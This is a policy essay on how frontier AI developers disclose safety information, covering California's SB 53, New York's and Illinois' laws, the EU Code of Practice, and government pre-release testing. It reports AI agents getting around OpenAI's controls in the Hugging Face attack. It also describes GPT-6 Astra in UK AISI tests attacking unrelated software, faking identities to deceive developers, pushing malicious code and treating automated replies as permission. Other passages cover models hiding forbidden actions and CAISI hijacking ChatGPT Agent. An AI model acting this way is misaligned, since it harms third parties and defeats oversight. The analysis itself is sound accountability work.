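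The argument assumes that the developer has the information and that the government can use it. Kolt and colleagues want the recipients in government to have secure systems, technical skill, the power to respond and enough independence to do so impartially, and they expect governments to need time to build this up. The developer can also lack the information. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened.

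This argument also justifies reporting to governments better than it justifies reporting to everyone. Under the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, only governments would receive details of how companies train and deploy their models. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards. The proposal does not include the general public among the recipients, so publication needs a different justification.

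One possible reason to publish is that reports provide evidence for later laws. Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify", and support it with the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they encouraged doubt. Lawsuits eventually made the internal documents public, and a 1998 settlement led to payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. Earlier disclosure might have saved lives and money. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives, and their argument requires only that a company with private knowledge and something to sell may not volunteer bad news.

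Bommasani and colleagues' own report is a good test of this argument because it uses system cards as evidence. Between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, they added warnings from three companies. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, OpenAI thought its models were close to helping novices make biological threats, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. They concluded from such statements that evidence of these dangers had grown since the draft. Documents that companies published with their products had reached advisers to California's governor within weeks, and the state later passed a disclosure law, SB 53.

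This example shows that publishing test results can inform policy, but it is weaker evidence that publishing the reasons for a release decision can. The quoted statements are mostly warnings, and a company that wants to sell a model usually has more reason to play down its dangers than to exaggerate them. Readers can therefore give these warnings some credit before anyone checks them. A company's assurance that its safeguards are good enough deserves less credit. Bommasani and colleagues also drew mainly on results and ratings, and much less on companies' reasons for releasing the models.

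Published reasons should matter more when outsiders want to hold a company to its own policy. To do that, they need a precise policy, an account of how the company applied it, and some way to make their objections count. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can significantly help well-supported teams make new chemical or biological weapons. In the Mythos Preview card, the company conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview already did this, as did many other models, simply by making such teams more productive.

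Anthropic used a narrower reading, in which a model meets the threshold only if it provides help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. That seems sensible, since a threshold that many existing models had already crossed would be useless as a warning. But the company was interpreting its own rule in its own favour, and wrote that it would probably revise the wording. According to Samadi, a version of the policy that took effect on 26 May changed this threshold. Because Anthropic had explained its reading, outsiders could see that the decision did not match the rule, but they had no power to make the company follow the rule as written.

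Publication may also spread good practice. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to improve their frameworks when they learn about each other's risks and safeguards. To encourage participation, they would share reports only with developers that contribute their own. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which a company that cuts corners attracts attention. Both ideas work only if rivals learn enough to copy a practice and have a reason to do so.

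Encouragingly, OpenAI has acknowledged parallels between its reports and Anthropic's, and both companies now split access to their strongest models. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, or both may have found the obvious answer to the same problem. Either way, the reasons given for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra included too little detail for other developers to learn much beyond the fact that the problem exists.

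The most ambitious argument concerns who should make decisions that put the public at risk. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a driver can choose to wear a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. A company that exposes people to danger without their consent owes them at least an explanation, and in a democracy they should be able to use that explanation to change the rules.

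OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to publish how they make deployment decisions. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could not approve or block a release under this plan, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

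Both halves of that position are defensible. Voters could set general rules and leave each product to the company, as they do in most industries. But judging by Astra, whose pre-release process did not invite their views, voters would then have little say over a particular risk. Publishing the reasons for a release lets people object to it, and perhaps vote differently later, but the company still makes the choice.

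### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that published detail could help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies can describe risks in general terms and keep specific weaknesses private until someone has fixed them. This reply is especially strong for release decisions. A company can explain who approved Astra, and why they preferred a broad release to a narrow one, without revealing any part of an exploit. Decisions to accept a known weakness in a safeguard are harder to publish, because a full explanation might show attackers where to look. Companies should give those details to a government body that can keep them secure.

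Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Bommasani and colleagues answer that disclosure does little harm if competitors already know the information, and that companies can give sensitive material to the government in confidence. They add that firms already produce much of this information for internal use. I find the first point less reassuring for decisions than for tests, because a rival would probably be eager to learn which launch dates and products a company had considered.

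 A company could reduce this cost by publishing the safety reasons at release and the commercial ones later.

Disclosure can also reassure people more than it should. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that readers may mistake tests before a release for a guarantee of safety. The usual remedy is to state the limits plainly, as Anthropic did when it wrote that it was not confident it had found all the problems of this kind in its models and its own safety processes. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra could give false reassurance in a subtler way, because it suggests that OpenAI has a high standard and that GPT-6 Astra met it. OpenAI has not published that standard, so nobody outside the company knows how narrowly the released model passed.

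A related complaint is that safety reports are partly advertising. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called the model its most capable and, by essentially all its measures, its best aligned. Customers can take even a warning about hacking skills as a sign that the model is powerful. But the card also includes findings that a pure advertisement would leave out: on rare occasions, Anthropic's models had taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them deliberately. Readers can give more weight to statements that make a model harder to sell and to claims checked by outsiders.

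Companies that admit problems may suffer for it. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor brought alarmed headlines, while a developer that never measured this would have had nothing to report. Whether such coverage drives customers away is hard to tell, but managers could reasonably worry that it will. A legal duty on all developers to disclose would reduce the disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues also expect openness to protect companies with sound practices from lawsuits. That may be optimistic where the record shows that a company knew about a risk and accepted it.

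A duty to publish reasons could face legal problems in the United States, where the constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. According to the California report, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that requires highly subjective statements. The number of times a model failed a test is a fact, while the company's reasons for accepting that number are much closer to opinion, so lawmakers may find it easier to require the test results than the reasoning.

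Finally, disclosure may replace binding rules, a problem critics call "transparency washing". Tobacco is again a cautionary example. The first US rule, in 1966, required one line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weaker federal rules later overrode state efforts to do more. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure helps journalists, researchers and governments demand accountability, especially if the government plans in advance how it will use the information.

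That condition matters because a government that collects reports without deciding what would make it act gains little from them. The same concern applies to OpenAI's plan to replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal framework. The plan goes well beyond a warning label, since it includes outside audits and enforceable penalties, but the penalties would not give the government power to stop a release.

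### A proposal to identify the choices

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, November 2026) proposed a way to make companies' judgements easier to find. The EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers must make choices that science alone can't settle. Developers would state what they chose at each point and the principles behind it. The office would not tell them what to choose, but it could compare companies, notice which ones regularly took unusual positions, and challenge their reasons.

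Two of her examples come from Astra's system card. In the first, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which means it would rather overestimate the model than miss an ability. She considers this defensible but objects that the company presented it as merely a technical step, though readers can undo the choice because the card gives both scores. The stronger example is that OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and no further test could have determined how much of that loss the public should accept.

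In the third example, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena allows that either decision may have been made in good faith, but she argues that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on that.

Companies might fill in such a list with stock phrases, and the office would still depend on them to describe their motives honestly. But empty or evasive entries are easier to spot in a fixed list than in a report that each company designs for itself. To cover a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, the list would need an entry for the decision to withhold a model, including the standard the model failed to meet.

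## What the law requires developers to disclose

Until 2026, American developers published safety reports voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and made some of this reporting compulsory. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union also has rules for these companies, but under them developers give most of the information to a regulator and much less to the public.

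### Which developers and dangers SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The count includes later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve the model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

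Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risk. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue would have to publish little more than the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under the act for ignoring its duties.

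The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

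The legal definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, so OpenAI needs more than that framework to comply with the law. But the definition is narrower on hacking. If a criminal gang directed a model through a billion-dollar attack, the attack would have human oversight, so it seems to fall outside the definition. Much of the concern about models with a High cybersecurity rating is that they could help people carry out attacks like this.

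### What California makes public

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets and tests capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the legislature dropped provisions including a mandatory "kill switch", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

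The developer also has to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. For a large developer, this report must summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else it did to follow its framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough.

The deadline is probably the most useful part of SB 53's disclosure requirements. It has no exception for experimental products, the label Google used to explain its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law does exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would struggle to use that exemption for a model it had opened to non-paying users. Whether the law would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro also depends on how much computing power went into it. Developers have more discretion over updates, because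 each one decides, and explains in its framework, how much a model must change before it needs a new report.

The required summary could be one paragraph for each of the four items, so a company could cut its reports to far less than OpenAI published about Astra and still comply. The law also does not require a developer to explain why it released a model. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when it decides on a release, but a company could follow this general procedure without ever explaining a particular decision. The law requires the report only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra.

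Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than the Seoul commitments, under which a company could leave information out without telling anyone.

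No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the statute, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. The statute doesn't specify whether a report that is ten days late is one violation or ten. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a company more than the fine.

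### What only the state sees

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, and are exempt from the state's public records law.

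All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are confidential too. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines the incidents and omits names.

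The definition of an incident is narrow, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack was far below the required scale. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's controls but wrote openly about it, so it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI. The clause also requires that the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk and not come from a test designed to bring it out.

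OpenAI may have reported the attack anyway. Because the reports are confidential, the public could not tell.

Employees can also disclose risks. A frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for warning the Attorney General or a federal authority, with reasonable cause, of a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which staff saw warning signs weeks earlier, but only if one of them recognised the danger as catastrophic.

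### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's online copy of the statute, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires nearly the same public documents. It differs mainly in what developers must tell the state and how soon.

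The amending bill that the New York State Senate published gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't delay the report by continuing to investigate. A developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. A large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it files a statement of its owners and contacts, renews it every two years and pays a share of the regulator's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the developer doesn't have to pass a safety test.

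New York's law requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's law doesn't include those words. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's emergency office has no comparable general power, so New York may be the one to decide how much detail is enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department can share incident reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general, and will produce a yearly report from 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

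Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

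The state also gets a redacted copy of the audit. The auditor can see the developer's unredacted documents, but officials who want to check a redacted passage would presumably have to ask for it.

The remaining differences are small. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires incident reports within 72 hours, as New York does. The reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security office. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every year and publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make comparisons easier. The penalties match New York's. Most provisions take effect in 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duty to publish a framework begins in 2028, but a large developer will already have published one for California.

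### The EU's report to the regulator

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU rules cover more models. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

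The act leaves most of the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

Under the code, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer identified, the tests, the safeguards and the work of independent evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how large the safety margin is, what could make the justification fail, and how it reached its decision. OpenAI signed the code, so for the models it offers in the EU, the regulator should receive many of the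 reasons missing from the public account of Astra.

The report goes to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public. The developer must provide it by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

The code requires developers to publish a summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. For some models that are no riskier than one already assessed, the code requires no public summary. Separately, the AI Act requires every provider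 of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data.

A developer can be franker about a safeguard's weak points when attackers won't read the report, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions. However, citizens have to trust the office to notice a bad argument, and journalists and independent researchers can't help it do so. In California, many more people can examine the reports, but the reports need not contain such an argument.

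The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and restrict the model's availability. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

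| Regime | What the public sees | What the regulator sees | By when | Who can sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; report on each released model, with risk summaries from large developers | Also summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Model report by release; internal use every three months or on the developer's schedule; incidents within 15 days | Attorney General, in court: up to $1 million per violation |
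| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | The same, plus owners and contacts | Incidents within 72 hours; the state must agree to any other schedule for internal use | Attorney General, in court: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027, with framework and audit from 2028) | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit | Incidents within 72 hours; audit within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Attorney General, in court: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
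| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Training-data summary; summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary | Full framework and Model Report, incident reports, and more on request | Model Report by market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim version; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; can also restrict or withdraw a model |

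### How a promise becomes enforceable

OpenAI mainly risked its reputation if it broke the rules in its first framework, published in 2023. Since January 2026, California law has allowed the state to fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework," although developers still write these frameworks themselves.

Legislators don't have to write technical standards that might be out of date within a year, and companies can adjust their tests as models change. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A commitment such as "we will not release a model rated High without these five safeguards" is easy to enforce, while OpenAI's provision for "holistic judgment", or its statement that a board committee "can review" decisions, is almost impossible to break.

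If a company changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require publication before the change takes effect, so a developer could apparently weaken a rule, release a model under the new one and tell the public four weeks later. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to its justification.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

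The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated its cybersecurity capability as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had broken its own framework. Nolan explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent such a model from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place at release.

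OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

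The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI had acknowledged that it has no definitive test for such autonomy and relies on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes the company's position a little awkward because it introduces the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" much like a colleague. The two statements can both be true, since working for hours under a user's direction differs from working independently for days or weeks, but OpenAI would need to distinguish clearly between these kinds of work.

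Under the statute, if the Attorney General accused OpenAI of misleading people about its compliance, the company could defend itself by showing that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith, and the ambiguity would help it do so. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct, or at least that the text allowed it. If the new explanation changed the framework in substance, OpenAI had until about 7 March to publish a modified version with a justification.

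The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, because a company that knows its rule is unclear can rewrite it before a release, when nobody can suspect it of choosing the meaning that suits the product. Whether OpenAI broke the law still depends on the wording of the framework and on evidence about the model's autonomy that outsiders have not seen.

When Nolan reported on the dispute on 10 February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Private groups cannot sue for the penalty. If the office looked into the complaint and decided not to sue, the public might never find out, and other developers would not learn how California interprets an unclear framework.

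The case might also make companies that fear lawsuits slower to give precautionary ratings, because OpenAI's caution in rating the model High gave its critics their argument. SB 53's ban on misleading statements creates an opposing incentive, since a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous would risk breaking the ban by calling it safe. A framework could avoid much of the problem by stating which safeguards a precautionary rating requires.

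### What California still has to settle

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, examines how California should put the law into practice. It builds on the "trust but verify" approach of the earlier California report, which some of them helped write. It identifies three important open choices: which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents.

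California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions that determine which developers the law covers by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered, which they often can't do now because the computing power used to train a model may be secret. A threshold based on computing power also won't cover a dangerous model if its developer finds a way to train it with less. The legislature would have to pass any changes the department recommends.

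A regulator that accepts a vague framework in the first year will find it hard to reject the same wording later. But very detailed rules might make a company slow to replace a test that has stopped working. A sensible minimum would be a framework specific enough for an outsider to tell what the company would have to do to violate it.

If developers report every suspicious action by an agent, a small office could miss the important ones. But if they report only what the definition clearly covers, the office may not hear about an event like the Hugging Face attack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

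One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. All three organizations have a stake in its recommendations about coverage and detail, which is a reason to read those recommendations with some care, though so few people know this subject well that such moves are hard to avoid.

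### No general federal duty

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to tell the government when a model behaves dangerously. According to Latham & Watkins, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and the administration might later add mandatory federal incident reporting. Other federal duties may apply, for example, when a company has a government contract or when a breach exposes certain kinds of data. They do not cover an AI agent that escapes a test and harms nobody.

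The federal government can still act against a model it knows about. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (16 June 2026) covers what the law firm calls a "federal suspension" of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had launched the week before. A reporting duty would matter most for models officials don't know about, such as the internal one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

For now, a federal agency might hear of such an event from the company, a whistleblower, a journalist or a state. California's emergency office may pass an incident report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and it must first strongly consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets. California and New York can let developers follow a future federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own, if it is at least about as strict.

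Congress could override the state laws altogether, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a federal law replaced them without requiring developers to report incidents, the federal government would lose even the information that states can now choose to share.

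## How governments and auditors check the claims

California can fine a large developer for misleading people about catastrophic risk, but its officials learn about that risk mostly from documents the developer writes. To catch a false or careless claim, someone outside the company has to test the model or examine the evidence behind the report.

Outside checks would matter even if every developer were honest, because a company's own staff make the judgements behind a rating and choose the findings for the summary. The company also makes money if they conclude that it can release the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. They add that published reports rarely contain enough detail to show a test's exact conditions, or whether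 the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Publishing more would solve only part of the problem, because some of the missing details, such as a safeguard's weak points, should stay secret. Someone still has to review them in confidence. At present, government institutes and private evaluators invited by developers do most of this work. Brundage and colleagues want to add auditors with much deeper access.

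### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements with developers, who give them early access and often turn off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the institute can find out what a model could do in a cyberattack.

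These tests, like a developer's own, can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. They also don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on.

Government testers can also find faults that a product's developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an agent that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI learned how the system worked during early access and then attacked the released version, which suggests that a short period before launch isn't enough for this kind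 of testing.

The British institute can't require developers to give it access to their models. In 2024, according to wired-gov, a parliamentary committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access for pre-release tests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from September 2026, states that the institute still has no statutory power, and that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release. Anthropic could therefore release Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first.

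The minister Kanishka Narayan defended the government's light approach in an answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's role is to build evidence about the risks. This makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications, but it works less well for a model that could attack other people's computers before anyone has bought it.

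### What the British tests of Astra added

OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of its record on past coding tasks. AISI's simulated hacking exercises, in which internet access had apparently been left on by accident, were much less ordinary. According to OpenAI, earlier attempts at the exercises had failed, and other AI models produced the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

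The institute also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Under these conditions, Astra sometimes attacked software unrelated to the exercise. It invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

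The newer model behaved worse in this test but better in OpenAI's. Both results can be right, because a model has much more reason to attack a stranger's software in a nearly impossible hacking exercise than in a normal coding task. Astra is also better at hacking, so part of the gap in completed attacks may reflect skill. But skill doesn't explain everything, because the institute found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's comparison alone would lead a reader to expect.

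The headline's "despite being told not to" is a little unfair, because Astra rarely did this once the instructions prohibited internet use more clearly. The 29.2% is also well above the 12% calculated from the counts in OpenAI's card. The institute was still doing follow-up experiments when the card was published, so the higher figure probably comes from different runs or a different way of counting, not from Astra getting worse during September.

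In 81% of cases, according to the card, Astra asked for permission before it attacked, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a good habit, but it offers little protection if the model treats an automated reply as approval.

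The biggest doubt is still whether Astra knew that its targets were fake, since it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked it. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

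OpenAI's card included a short account of the hacking tests on release day, but no figures for older models. AISI published the comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Customers had to wait until then to learn whether Astra was more likely than Sol to hack, although AISI had tested Astra before the launch. AISI also publishes a good deal in its own name, including posts on GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. These give the public an account that the developer didn't write, but they don't give AISI any power over a release.

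### An accident during government testing

The institute has had an incident similar to the Hugging Face one. During a cyber test in the summer of 2026, AI agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

In a post on outside cyber tests of its models, OpenAI explains that the institute told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It also gave them live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was also involved, and the institute later published an analysis of why that model had pursued an attack on outside software.

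AISI deserves credit for disclosing this, but a government tester should have been well placed to avoid the mistake, since the exercise was meant to measure how capable the models were. AISI published an update on its security changes on 1 October, and it ran its next big network test without internet access. That is safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would have the internet. Any government that wants deeper access to dangerous models will have to pay for test facilities at least as secure as those it expects from developers.

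### The White House review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order assigned the details to a group led by the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finished the framework by the beginning of August and had still not published it in September. Participation is voluntary. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part. The public knows Astra went through the process because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the review "productive" but didn't say what the government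 had tested or found.

The White House did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to pass them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Companies may also share more information if their rivals won't see it. De Mooy, a critic of the process, accepts that governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, and that some technical details should be secret.

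The government does not need to hide the whole framework. De Mooy notes that for decades the US published the encryption strength that triggered its export rules but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies knew whether the rules covered them, and spies learned little. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The group argues, in the words of its staff member Tim Harper, that the public "has a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is".

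Outsiders still don't know:

- which abilities make a model subject to review, and what standard it has to meet
- when the 30 days start, and what happens if officials haven't finished by the end
- how the government chose the roughly 100 organisations that can use restricted models early
- how a company can challenge a decision
- whether any review has changed a model or its safeguards.

The last of these matters most for anyone judging a release. A model that has "completed" the review may have passed easily, passed after changes, or reached the end of the period. De Mooy expects that the government could encourage participation by letting companies announce that their models had successfully completed the review. Customers would then see a government endorsement without knowing which of these outcomes it reflected.

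De Mooy would make release the default when the review time runs out, unless officials cite a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Officials could do all of this without revealing any test questions.

The review can't formally stop a release, because the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement, but companies may not feel free to refuse. In the weeks after Trump signed the order, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days under an export control order, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved users for two weeks before a wider release. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they think resisting would hurt them more.

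Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. AISI's list of publications for July still includes a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the British government now seems to tell the public more about American models than the US government does.

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

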